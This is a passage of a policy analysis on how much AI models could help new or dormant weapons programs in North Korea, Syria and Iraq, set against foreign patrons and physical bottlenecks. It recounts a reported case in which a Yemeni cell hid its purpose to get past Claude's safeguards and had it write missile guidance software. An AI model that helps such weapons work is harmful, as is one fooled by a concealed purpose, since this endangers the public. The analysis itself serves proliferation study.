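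Sanctions make it harder to buy the expensive chips needed to run the largest open-weight models. This is a smaller obstacle for a single weapons program than for a country that wants to use AI throughout its government, because the program needs fewer servers. ODNI estimates that North Korea nets at least $1 billion a year from cryptocurrency theft and other financial crime, and a few smuggled servers would cost a tiny fraction of that. Smaller models run on an ordinary workstation.

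### Where a model could help a new program

A program at this stage is likely to have gaps in five areas: trained staff, access to foreign literature, troubleshooting, coordination between institutes, and equipment. A downloaded model would help with some of these much more than others.

**Trained staff.** North Korea has long sent scientists abroad to study, but UN sanctions adopted in 2016 bar other countries from teaching its citizens several advanced subjects and suspend most official scientific cooperation, except in medicine. A model can replace part of a foreign course. It can explain theory in Korean, set and correct exercises, and answer questions that a junior officer might be afraid to ask a superior. Such tutoring should be most useful to people moving from a related field, such as a vaccine technician who joins a research team.

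The trials with novices suggest that AI can't replace practice. It would shorten recruits' classroom training but leave the longer, practical part largely unchanged.

A downloaded AI model seems very well suited to giving North Korean researchers access to foreign scientific literature. Most North Koreans can use only a domestic network that is cut off from the global internet, and the authorities watch those who are allowed beyond it. The model contains a compressed and imperfect version of a large scientific library, works without a connection, and can translate. An institute could give it to 50 people without letting any of them onto the global internet.

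However, the most important institutes probably have other ways to get papers. Adams reports that North Korea spies on foreign academics and on defense and aerospace companies partly to help its weapons development, and hackers who can steal missile designs can presumably get journal articles too. AI therefore mostly helps a favored institute search, translate and understand what it already has. A provincial laboratory with a poor library would gain more, but it is less likely to be doing important weapons work. In either case, the model may lack the information the staff are looking for, because some developers leave sensitive biological data out of training.

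An always-available AI adviser is more valuable for troubleshooting in a new program than in a mature one, because a new program has nobody who has seen the fault before and a mature one usually does. Given a description of a failure, even a model a few months behind the frontier can suggest a dozen possible causes and an order in which to check them.

When staff ask an AI model why something failed, they have to describe the failure accurately, which requires instruments and the habit of recording details that seem unimportant. An inexperienced team may then try the model's suggestions in the order listed, and each wrong one may waste weeks. The model probably helps on balance, but how much depends on the quality of the laboratory.

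**Coordination.** A model can draft schedules and summarize one institute's report for another, but it can't make rival directors share their results or make it safe to tell Kim Jong Un that a project is late. North Korea's nuclear and missile programs show that the state can bring many organizations together when its leader insists. If it has never done this for the biological program, the likeliest reason is that the leadership hasn't wanted the program enough. NDU Press notes that the nuclear and missile programs already seem to provide a credible deterrent against an outside military threat. AI would add almost nothing to the biological program if the leadership is content to leave it half finished.

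Of the program's gaps, equipment is the one AI can do least to fill. Adams judges that North Korea "very likely relies on imported materials, goods, and technical knowledge" for its weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and gets dual-use goods mainly through procurement networks in China and Russia. AI could do some of those networks' office work, much as Claude did for the procurement manager in Moscow. It might also help staff get more out of an old machine or recognize that a cheaper one would do. But someone still has to sell the machine, ship it and supply spare parts, and sanctions target those steps.

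AI would thus help most with foreign literature and the theoretical part of training, and somewhat less reliably with troubleshooting. These gains come early in a program's development, but North Korea's biological program seems least developed in the later stages, where equipment and practical experience matter more.

### The missile cell in Yemen

The clearest observed case of AI standing in for missing engineers involves a different kind of weapon. Anthropic's misuse report describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guided weapons. The report does not name the group behind the cell or tie the cell to the Houthi movement, which Iran has armed for years and which controls most of the north.

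The cell had three projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles that was to include a hypersonic glide vehicle. Such vehicles are very fast and maneuverable, and only a few countries have tested them. The projects were ambitious for a group short of programmers, and only the rocket is known to have reached a field test.

The cell lacked people to write the software that steers and stabilizes a vehicle in flight. It used Claude "in place of human software engineers", according to the company. Its members ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They started from existing open-source software, had Claude adapt it to their hardware, and tested the results in simulated flights. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the cell hid what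 the software was for, and others got through.

The cell then fired a rocket in a test that appears to have failed, and within hours it asked Claude to work out why. Anthropic does not say what Claude answered, whether the answer was right, or whether the software caused the failure. It found no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation tools that ran offline without Claude.

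How much AI added depends on what the cell would have done without it. It might have tried to recruit programmers, which is hard in a poor country at war, or asked a foreign sponsor for finished software. Compared with recruiting, using the model probably saved a great deal of time, and may have made the difference between having guidance software and having none. If a sponsor was willing to supply the software, the model added much less. Anthropic acknowledges that it saw only part of the program, so it can't determine which alternative is the right comparison.

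The failed test is weak evidence either way. New rockets often fail, even when experienced teams build them, as North Korea's last attempt to launch a satellite did in May 2024. The failure does show that good simulation results were not enough. It also shows how the cell used the model when something went wrong, and a young program without senior engineers could be expected to do the same.

Apart from one case about the copying of models, the misuse cases in the report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, not the company's most capable models. The cell was therefore using models that were below the frontier at the time. A similar group may soon be able to do comparable work with a model it has downloaded.

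Like the other weapons designers in the report, though, the cell's members were not beginners, since they already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. Claude did the programming, the one part of the work they couldn't do themselves. North Korea doesn't have that gap, because it has so many programmers that it rents them out to foreign companies under false names.

### From guidance software to chemistry and biology

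Part of the Yemeni method would work in a chemical or biological program. Such programs also need statisticians, data analysts and people who write software for instruments. A new program could use a model for this desk work and keep its few scientists at the bench. Its staff could also consult the model within hours of a failure, as the cell did, instead of waiting for a foreign adviser's next visit.

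The central achievement would not transfer so easily to a biological or chemical program, where the model's output is advice or analysis and people still have to make something with it. Guidance software is a component of the weapon, so a model that writes it has made part of the weapon.

Feedback is also much slower in biology than in rocketry. The cell could run a simulated flight, change the code and run it again at almost no cost, because the physics of flight is well understood. Nobody has a comparable simulator for growing living organisms at scale. When a rocket fails, it does so within seconds and in plain view. A culture can fail over days without an obvious cause, and the next attempt may take weeks. Chemistry lies in between, because reactions are more predictable than organisms but still behave differently in a full-sized plant than in a laboratory flask.

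The cell also benefited from a large civilian community of hobbyists and companies that have published drone software for years. Any capable model has learned from that software. Much of the practical knowledge about chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, is in closed archives or in the memories of people who signed secrecy agreements.

The Yemeni case is therefore strong evidence that AI can replace programmers in a small weapons team, but much weaker evidence about whether it could replace the experienced production staff that a young biological program lacks.

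### AI or a foreign patron?

States that lacked skills have usually tried to get them from other states, as North Korea has done repeatedly. RAND's *Uncertainties in the North Korean Nuclear Threat* (2010) cites some evidence that outsiders supplied fissile material and helped design its nuclear weapons, including making them small enough for missiles, but stresses that the extent of that help is uncertain.

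The best-known supplier was A. Q. Khan. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when Khan's network collapsed, wrote in his 2006 memoir that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges and coached its engineers, partly during their visits to secret Pakistani plants. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. Libya dealt with the same network but never got past small groups of centrifuges.

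Foreign help, like AI, seems to have done most for the customer that already had skilled people. North Korea already had a nuclear workforce that could learn from the samples, and its engineers had apparently seen a working plant. A good model could have explained the drawings to North Korea or Libya, but it couldn't have replaced a visit to the plant or fixed Libya's shortage of engineers.

Russia is now the more important patron. Russia and North Korea signed a strategic partnership treaty in June 2024 that names biology, artificial intelligence, information technology, space and nuclear energy as fields for joint research, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The treaty presents this cooperation as peaceful. NK News (2025) reported that the State Department has warned that some of it could breach Russia's obligations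 under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

According to Adams, North Korea has sent Russia more than 150 ballistic missiles and 11,000 troops since 2024, and has received technical, diplomatic and economic support for its nuclear and military programs in return. In 2025, the DIA expected Russian technology, expertise and materials to advance the weapons programs of North Korea, China and Iran within three to five years. Correll was more guarded, telling Congress that North Korea gains money and "potentially technology".

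None of these statements mentions Russian help with biological or chemical weapons. The DIA listed help with space, nuclear and missile technology. The treaty's reference to biology could mean hospital laboratories and crop research. The medical exception in UN sanctions gives the two countries a legitimate reason for some exchanges, but it would also be a convenient cover for illicit ones. If the US is right about Russia's own program, Russia could offer nearly everything a new program lacks.

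| Gap | A downloaded model | A willing patron |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Teaches theory and does some desk-based jobs | Lends experienced people and trains recruits beside them |
| Foreign literature | Explains and translates much of what is public | Adds unpublished records and people who can interpret them |
| Troubleshooting | Suggests causes at any hour but can't inspect the plant | Sends someone who has met the fault before |
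| Coordination | Drafts plans and summaries | Can impose a working method, if the client accepts it |
| Equipment | Helps with paperwork | Supplies machines and spare parts |

North Korea's support for Syria is evidence for the right-hand column. In 2009 Greek authorities stopped a ship carrying a North Korean consignment of 14,000 protective suits and a box of reagents for detecting chemical agents to Syria, according to press reports collected by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A UN panel reported in 2018 that North Korea had made some 40 previously undisclosed shipments to Syria between 2012 and 2017, including building materials suitable for a chemical plant. One government told the panel that North Korean technicians were still working at Syrian chemical weapons and missile sites. Syria denied this and said the only North Koreans in the country were sports coaches.

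The panel relied partly on what governments chose to tell it, and protective suits have defensive uses. But if the reports are broadly right, Syria was getting goods and visiting specialists, the two things an AI model is least able to provide. The reports are another reason not to call North Korea's chemical program nascent, because sending specialists abroad suggests that it already had experienced people.

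A patron expects something in return and can stop helping, whereas North Korea can keep using a model it has already downloaded, whatever happens to its alliances. ODNI describes cooperation among Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as limited and mostly between pairs of countries, each with its own interests. Russia may be willing to trade missile technology for artillery shells and still not want a neighbor with a contagious weapon.

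AI and visiting experts can also complement each other. Such experts are scarce and expensive, and staff who have already learned the theory from a model can spend the visit on what only the expert can show them. Afterwards, they can use the model to review their notes and deal with minor faults themselves. AI may therefore help a program with an occasional patron more than one with no patron or one whose patron runs the plant on site.

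If a program used an AI model to manage with fewer visits from foreign technicians, the foreign help it received would be harder to detect. Outsiders learned about North Korea's dealings with Syria partly because someone intercepted a cargo or noticed the technicians. Fewer visits would give other governments fewer such chances, even if the model contributed little to the weapon itself.

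## Can AI help revive a dormant program such as Syria's?

In December 2024, rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad, whose government ran the Syrian program that North Korean technicians reportedly served. The new authorities want to destroy what is left of it. Raed al-Saleh, the minister who spoke for Syria at the CWC's annual conference in November 2026, used to attend for the White Helmets, volunteers who rescued victims of Assad's attacks (Attal 2026, *Al-Saleh*). The new government is unlikely to restart the program. The danger is that somebody else could use its people, papers or materials, and that AI might make this easier.

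### What is left in Syria

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed about 1,400 people and the United States threatened air strikes. International teams then removed 1,308 metric tons of chemical agents, according to *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026). The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Assad's government declared. But the declaration was incomplete, and Assad's forces kept using sarin and chlorine.

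The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its monthly report for May, lists 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved in the program, though some of these could turn out to be ordinary depots or offices. By then inspectors had visited just over 20 locations and thought at least four of them might have to be declared. They had also raised 26 questions about Syria's original declaration since 2014, and 19 were still open.

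That month, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites in central Syria and near the northern coast, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the bombs were of a type Assad's air force dropped in 2017. Syria then added several items to its declaration, including another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents, as Hammoud (2026) reports in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014.

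The work was still under way in late November. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's director-general, as saying that a team had just identified what it believed to be more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. She and several Syrian ministers had agreed to speed up the work. Ibrahim writes for Syria's state news agency, which has an incentive to report praise for Damascus, but the London-based newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat gives the same account of the bombs in *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

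Syria handed over 34 sealed boxes of its paper archive in January, containing more than 50,000 pages, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Three more boxes followed in March, and by June Syria's UN ambassador put the total at more than 60,000 pages, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

Much less is known about the program's staff. They worked for the Scientific Studies and Research Center, a state institute that still exists and has a new director. In 2017 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on 271 of the center's employees, saying they had expertise in chemistry and related subjects or had worked on the chemical program. Some former specialists have since talked to inspectors, but others have reason to hide. In July 2026 the Interior Ministry announced the arrest of a former senior official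 of the center (Jairoudieh, *Syria's Interior Ministry arrests former regime official over sarin weapons program*, 2026). The authorities say he ran sarin depots and weapons manufacturing (CNA, *Syria says arrested Assad-era officer specialising in chemical weapons*, 2026).

Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites soon after Assad fell. Its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said the aim was to keep the weapons from "the hands of radicals". The strikes presumably destroyed some equipment that a successor could have used, but they also destroyed evidence. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that the strikes had made the remnants harder to find and that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration to be possible.

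### Who else could use it?

An armed group is the most obvious candidate to revive the program, since the OPCW has concluded that Islamic State also used chemical weapons in Syria. A foreign government could hire former specialists or buy copies of their papers. A later Syrian government might also decide to restart the program, and it would inherit the research center and the original documents.

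For an armed group, leftover weapons would be more useful than advice on making new ones, and Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) treats stray stockpiles as the main security threat. In August 2025, former experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors asked the government to leave the cylinders in place, then waited months until the area was safe enough to visit. When they arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they didn't know where the cylinders were. The next day they said someone had removed them in December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard, where inspectors saw parts that may have come from them.

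The scrapyard story is plausible in a country with so much war debris. Still, a cooperative government lost track of suspected chemical weapons it knew about, on a base it controlled. AI barely affects the risk of such weapons being stolen, because someone who steals a finished weapon has skipped the stages where advice would help.

A state's ability to produce weapons again depends partly on how much of its old program is still usable.

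### How a stopped program decays

When a program collapses, its staff disperse first. Some emigrate, some go to prison, and many take jobs in refineries, universities or hospitals. Those who stay in a related field keep part of their skill, but nobody practices the weapons work itself.

A team can lose a specialty it needs long before most of its members have left. Suppose a process needs ten specialties, with two trained people in each, and everyone has a 10% chance each year of becoming unavailable. After five years, each person has a 59% chance of still being available (0.9⁵). A specialty is lost only if both of its people have gone, so each has about an 83% chance of surviving (1 − 0.41²). The chance that all ten survive is about 16% (0.83¹⁰). After ten years it is below 1%, although about a third of the staff are still available. These numbers are invented, and a running program would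 train replacements. But a collapse stops the training, and a wave of arrests can remove both experts in a specialty at once.

Records last longer than teams, but they become harder to use because weapons staff write for colleagues who know the code names and the equipment. A newcomer who reads that a batch "went as agreed with the workshop" can't tell what was agreed. Related papers may also be separated, with a purchase order in one ministry and the test result needed to understand it in another, or in a retired officer's house.

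A dormant program loses equipment when inspectors destroy it, air strikes hit it or looters take it, and a factory manager may use a suitable vessel to make something legal. Its chemicals also decay. In August 2025 the OPCW took samples from deteriorating barrels buried in Syria and found a chemical warfare agent together with its breakdown product.

### What a model could and could not restore

AI could help most with the records. At 100 pages a day, one reader would need about two and a half years to get through 60,000 pages, and ten readers would need about three months. A language model could produce a rough translation and index much faster. It could then look for links that readers who each saw only a tenth of the archive would miss, such as two code names that always appear with the same supplier.

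How much this helps depends on who is reading. A state that can assign ten trusted Arabic-speaking chemists saves a few months, a small saving in a project that will take years. A small group, or a foreign service short of Arabic speakers, saves more. In either case the model would have to guess at some code names, and its wrong guesses can look as convincing as its right ones. A veteran of the program could correct them quickly, so a model and one cooperative veteran would probably be much more useful than the model alone.

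The second possible use is training replacement staff. As with North Korea's recruits, a model could shorten classroom instruction but not hands-on practice, which would require working equipment and someone to point out their mistakes.

Suppose a model could completely replace the five specialties in the invented program above that involve the most desk work. Only the other five would then have to survive. The chance that they all do is about 40% after five years, compared with 16% for the full ten. After ten years it is only 6%. Even on this generous assumption, AI only delays the loss of a working team, because the team still depends on the specialties AI can't replace.

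The team would also need a plant to work in, and AI can't bring back a demolished building or a destroyed stock of ingredients. The state would have to buy and build again while other governments, which had just spent years dismantling the old program, watched.

### Iraq after 1991

Iraq is the best historical test, because its government wanted to keep the option of restarting its weapons programs and investigators later searched the country for the results. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors supervised the destruction of its main chemical weapons complex at Muthanna, and later of the biological plant at Al Hakam. Saddam Hussein's government tried to keep the specialists. Around 1992 it moved many nuclear scientists into its military industry. It forbade them to leave their jobs or the country, and in the late 1990s it raised their pay.

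The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of more than 1,000 people, searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Its final report (2004), often called the Duelfer report, found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. The group also judged how quickly each program could have restarted.

| Program | What Iraq still had in 2003 | What it lacked | Iraq Survey Group's judgment |
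|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Experienced specialists and a partly rebuilt civilian industry | Some imported ingredients and the sophistication of its pre-1991 industry | Large amounts of mustard agent in three to six months. One former expert said nerve agents would take up to two years, given imports |
| Biological | The core scientists and some dual-use equipment | A dedicated production plant | An elementary program within weeks or months, but great difficulty in producing effectively |
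| Nuclear | Some scientists, hidden documents and a few components | Almost all the industrial base for making a bomb | Ability to rebuild had decayed steadily since 1991 |

Nobody tested these judgments. They rest largely on interviews with scientists who had reason to play down what they could do, since many were in custody or afraid of prosecution. The interviewers worked for governments that had gone to war over weapons that turned out not to exist, and a finding that Iraq could have restarted quickly was convenient for them. But the group had better access to sites and people than any outside team has had in a country that didn't want to be inspected.

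If the estimates are roughly right, AI would have changed little. The estimate of three to six months for mustard agent assumed that the old specialists would do the work, so a model would have duplicated what they knew. The two-year estimate for nerve agents depended on imports, and the group found no credible sign that Iraq had tried to buy the necessary chemicals in large quantities.

Iraq's nuclear program is closer to a case where AI might be expected to help. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the work on centrifuges, buried documents and sample components in his garden and handed them over to US officials in 2003. The papers had survived for 12 years, and Obeidi was still alive to explain them. The Iraq Survey Group still concluded that the program's intellectual capital had decayed, despite the government's efforts to keep its scientists. An AI model could have slowed that decay a little by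 explaining Obeidi's papers to younger engineers, but Iraq would still have had no factory in which to build centrifuges. Libya had a similar problem, with drawings but nobody to use them.

Events after the invasion are more relevant to the fear that others will use what a state program leaves behind. The survey group found that a network of insurgents had recruited an inexperienced Baghdad chemist in late 2003 to make chemical weapons. Their attempts failed, and the survey group broke up the network in 2004, but it was alarmed at how quickly the insurgents had found people and supplies. Islamic State did better a decade later, with help from an engineer known as Abu Malik. According to US Central Command, he had worked at Muthanna under Saddam and joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005. An air strike killed him in January 2015, but Islamic State used chemical weapons in both Iraq and Syria.

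The veteran plausibly explains why Islamic State did better than the insurgents of 2003, but this is unproven, because Islamic State also held Mosul, with its university laboratories, while the insurgents worked in hiding. It is more doubtful that a good model could now take his place. A model might well have helped the inexperienced chemist avoid some mistakes, but in the laboratory trials beginners with AI did only slightly better than those without it.

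### When the plant outlives the staff

AI should matter most to a revival when the facilities and records have survived but the staff are gone, because the successor then mainly lacks people who can explain the records. When the facilities are gone, better explanations don't bring production much closer.

Neither Iraq nor Syria fits the favorable case, in which a plant remains after its staff have gone. Iraq's chemical program had kept its people and recovered some of its industry, so it hardly needed a substitute for expertise. Its nuclear program had papers and some people but no plant. In Syria, the declared plants are gone, but work on the program ended at most two years ago, so many of the specialists are probably alive and of working age, and a successor with the money to rebuild could presumably find a few of them. The two countries therefore support the second part of the rule, that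 AI adds little without facilities, but don't test the first. The nearest examples of the favorable case are parts of mature programs, such as the American effort to make Fogbank again and the half-abandoned Russian branch at Shikhany.

Iraq's biological program suggests a qualification to the rule. Inspectors had demolished Al Hakam, but the survey group still thought that an elementary program could resume within months, because the scientists remained and dual-use equipment was available. The group called the scientists' know-how Iraq's most important biological asset. If a small program can manage with ordinary laboratories, losing its scientists is a greater barrier than losing its dedicated plant. AI that could replace some of what those scientists knew would then matter more than the rule implies. It would matter less for a state that wanted military quantities, which the group thought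 Iraq would have struggled to produce.

The new Syrian government's experience suggests that a successor needs more than documents and buildings to have a working program. The government has told the OPCW that it lacks both the resources and the expertise to finish eliminating the program by itself, and the OPCW agrees. Although it took over the sites and tens of thousands of pages of documents, it had to ask foreigners and Assad's former experts to explain what it owned. This evidence is limited, because the statement was part of an appeal for help, and taking weapons apart safely requires different skills from making them.

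This could change in two ways. First, in 15 years most of the Syrian specialists will have retired, and a successor government would have to rely on the archive and on models far better than today's. It would still have to build its plants first, so it would have a nascent program with unusually good records. Second, someone could find a working production line, along with its manuals, before inspectors do, and Syria would then be the favorable case. At least one production facility hidden by Assad's government remained hidden until 2026, and inspectors have yet to check most of the suspected sites. The OPCW (2026) has begun a complete inventory of sites, equipment and munitions.

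### An archive with two kinds of reader

The documents that help inspectors could also help a successor. Inspectors mainly want to know what Syria made, how much, where it went and who was responsible, while a successor would want to know how the staff made it and what went wrong. The same file often contains both kinds of information. For example, a report of a failed batch can reveal an undeclared workshop to an inspector and a serious mistake to an engineer.

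AI helps both inspectors and a successor read the archive, but the inspectors probably gain more. To get the whole picture, they must compare tens of thousands of pages with site visits, samples and interviews, and a model is well suited to finding contradictions on that scale. A successor needs only the small part of the archive about a process that worked, which a few experienced people could find by hand. The OPCW has scanned the documents and is analyzing them. It has had an expert group on AI since December 2024, but it did not say in its May report on Syria whether inspectors use a model on the archive.

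The interviews are a useful check on how complete the documents are. Inspectors learned about the cylinders near Aleppo from former experts. The boxes of documents that arrived later may mention the cylinders too, but readers can't tell from an archive alone which of its omissions matter.

The better organized the archive is, the more dangerous a leak would be. Sixty thousand unsorted pages are a little safer because a thief has to work out what they mean. An index that explains every code name removes that protection, since it helps a thief as well as an inspector. At least one set of Syrian originals has gone back to Damascus after scanning, so copies exist in two places, one of them held by a government that may not last.

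In 2006 the United States put captured Iraqi documents on a public website, partly so that volunteers could translate and search what officials had no time to read. UN officials got one document about chemical weapons removed that spring. In November the government shut the site down after The New York Times asked officials about complaints that other files described Iraq's nuclear weapons research in detail. Today a downloaded AI model on an isolated computer could do much of the translating and searching without anyone having to publish the documents. It would do the same for a successor that had stolen a copy of such documents.

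## How much does AI help when production, testing and delivery are the slow steps?

Reading an archive in a week instead of a year doesn't bring a weapon closer if the program is waiting for a building, a shipment or a field trial. Two simple calculations, one for time and one for the chance of success, illustrate how much these slow steps limit the gains from AI. All the program figures are invented because nobody has published real ones, so the results don't estimate any country's chances.

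### Time saved on a ten-year program

Suppose a program would take *T* years without AI. AI speeds up a share *f* of the critical path, and makes that share *s* times faster. The new time is

*T* × [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*].

The term 1 − *f* is the part of the work that AI leaves alone. Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. For a program that would otherwise take ten years, it gives these results:

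| Share of the critical path that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.1 | 9.5 years | 9.1 years | 9 years |
| *f* = 0.4 | 8 years | 6.4 years | 6 years |

With *f* at 0.4, a model that doubles the speed of the desk work saves two years. A model that makes it ten times faster saves another 1.6 years, and a perfect model would save only about five months more. With *f* at 0.1, any speedup beyond the first doubling saves at most six more months. A program that spends most of its time on physical work therefore loses little time by using a downloaded model instead of the best one.

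Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the same arithmetic to ordinary research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

The value of *f* depends on what is delaying a program. It should be small for a nascent program that still has to build a plant, and larger for a dormant one whose plant is intact but whose new staff can't interpret the records. Even in the dormant case, *f* may be smaller than it looks. In the Fogbank effort, AI might have helped chemists solve the chemistry problem faster, but construction and a dispute over safety rules also took years.

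The formula can also overstate the time AI saves, because when AI shortens one step, another step running alongside it may become the slower one. Suppose four years of research run alongside three years of construction, and six years of trials follow. Halving the research to two years shortens the program by one year, not the two the formula would give, because construction still takes three years.

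### Chance of success

The other calculation multiplies the chances of passing each stage, as in the five-stage formula given earlier, but uses four stages: knowledge, production, testing and delivery. Production includes obtaining the equipment and materials, and testing includes fixing whatever the tests reveal. AI improves only the knowledge stage, raising the chance of passing it from 0.95 to 0.99 for the mature program and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the dormant and nascent programs.

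| Program | Knowledge, without and with AI | Production | Testing | Delivery | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 0.95 → 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 69.3% | 72.2% |
| Dormant, facilities intact | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 11.5% | 23.0% |
| Nascent | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 2.9% |

In relative terms, AI helps the dormant and nascent programs equally, doubling each one's chance of getting a weapon, and barely helps the mature one. In percentage points, the dormant program gains the most, at 11.5, followed by the mature program at 2.9 and the nascent one at 1.4. The mature program is still the most likely to end up with a weapon.

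The dormant program's lead over the mature one depends heavily on the condition of its plant. If air strikes or inspectors have destroyed the plant, its chance of success at the production stage might be 0.1 instead of 0.6. AI then raises its overall chance from 1.9% to 3.8%, a smaller gain in percentage points than the mature program's. The mature program gains more whenever the dormant program's production figure is below about 0.15. An analyst who has never seen the site could easily misjudge that figure by enough to change which program appears to gain more.

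The assumption that AI doubles the knowledge figure matters just as much. Doubling is less than the gain novices made in the on-screen trials, but more than the Active Site study's central estimate of 1.4 times for laboratory tasks. If AI raised the figure only from 0.4 to 0.5, the dormant program with its plant intact would gain 2.9 points, the same as the mature one.

### What experts expect at each stage

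Both calculations assume that AI speeds up thinking but not production, testing or delivery. Bajema and Zarka asked respondents about every stage. Their questionnaire used rating scales, but the published appendix reports the results only in words, such as "most respondents agreed", so readers can't tell how much more helpful AI is at one stage than at another. The table below combines the appendix with the stage-by-stage judgments in the body of the study.

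| Stage | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Useful for simulation where good data exist | AI's greatest potential | Strong agreement that it helps |
| Acquisition | Some help with supply chains, none in making fissile material | Some help, limited by suppliers' checks and the need for practical skill | Among the most useful applications |
| Production | Small gains on ordinary components, doubts about the most sensitive ones | Two conflicting answers | Helps to tune a process, but can't automate most of it |
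| Weaponization | Helps with design and simulation | Limited, for lack of data | Less help than with acquisition |
| Delivery | Better guidance and planning | Mostly planning | Mostly planning |

The conflict over biological production matters because the success calculation assumes that AI has no effect on production. According to the survey summary, respondents saw AI and automation as major "uplifts" for scaling up production, especially for well-resourced programs. But a table of trends a few pages later describes AI as having a "limited impact on production scale-up and weaponisation".

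Both statements could be true. AI that runs modern automated equipment may greatly help a state that owns such equipment but do very little for one that doesn't. In that case, the calculation is roughly right for a poor nascent program and too pessimistic for a rich mature one.

The study expects AI to help little with biological weaponization because models have little data on it to learn from. Drug companies and universities produce data about growing organisms because it has civilian uses, but weaponization has few such uses. A state with its own archive of weapons tests is an exception.

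Respondents agreed most strongly about disinformation, such as false reports of an outbreak. The appendix lists disinformation, along with planning and operational support, among the areas where AI will have the greatest near-term impact. But a government can spread false reports without a weapon, so that finding does not mean the later stages are getting easier.

Even modest help from AI with production, testing and delivery would matter to a weak program. If AI added no knowledge but removed a tenth of the risk of failure at each of these steps, the nascent program's chance of success would rise from 1.4% to 2.5%. That is a 1.75-fold increase, nearly as much as it would gain from doubling its knowledge. The mature program's chance would rise only from 69.3% to 71.6%, because it had little risk left to remove.

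### Where scientists now get stuck

Civilian laboratories offer the best available check on these assumptions. Their scientists split their time between desk work and lab work, as weapons scientists do, and researchers can study them openly.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported that the obstacles had moved to physical experiments and checking results.

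Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and it relies on the scientists' own impressions of where their time goes. Still, the time formula predicts a growing backlog when *s* rises and *f* stays the same.

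Checking AI output also reduces the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Biologists have to check ideas in the laboratory because they can't test them against formal rules, as mathematicians can with proofs. *Conjecture Machines*, from Google DeepMind (2026), calls validating the expected increase in AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Checking is harder for a new weapons program because it has few earlier results to compare with AI suggestions.

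In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) used OpenAI's data to analyze more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's AI use. They warn that gains in some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

OpenAI also asked scientists to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), nearly all of the 250 respondents expected AI to bring it sooner. These are only expectations, and even a saving of a few weeks would count as "sooner".

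Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how much physical work limits AI's gains. It draws on about 207,000 research sessions and a survey of 528 scientists, and models how much more research the same budget could buy if every laboratory used AI fully. As Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports, today's AI would multiply output by 2.02 in statistics and by 1.41 in chemistry. If AI could do all the non-physical work, output would rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing and mathematics, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time.

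The ceiling of 16 comes from the model's price assumptions. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), these are $95 for an hour of a researcher's time and about $6 for AI to replace it, roughly a sixteenth as much. If AI became cheaper, the ceiling would rise in fields that work on paper and screens, but the laboratory sciences would still require physical work.

These model results leave out much of the cost of equipment and materials. They also measure output, not the time one project takes. With *f* at 0.6, the time formula limits the speed-up to 2.5 times, less than Anthropic's three to four. Freed researchers can move to the bench and run more experiments in parallel, but that alone would not raise the figure above 2.5. Anthropic's model presumably also lets laboratories do more cheap analysis and fewer experiments for each result.

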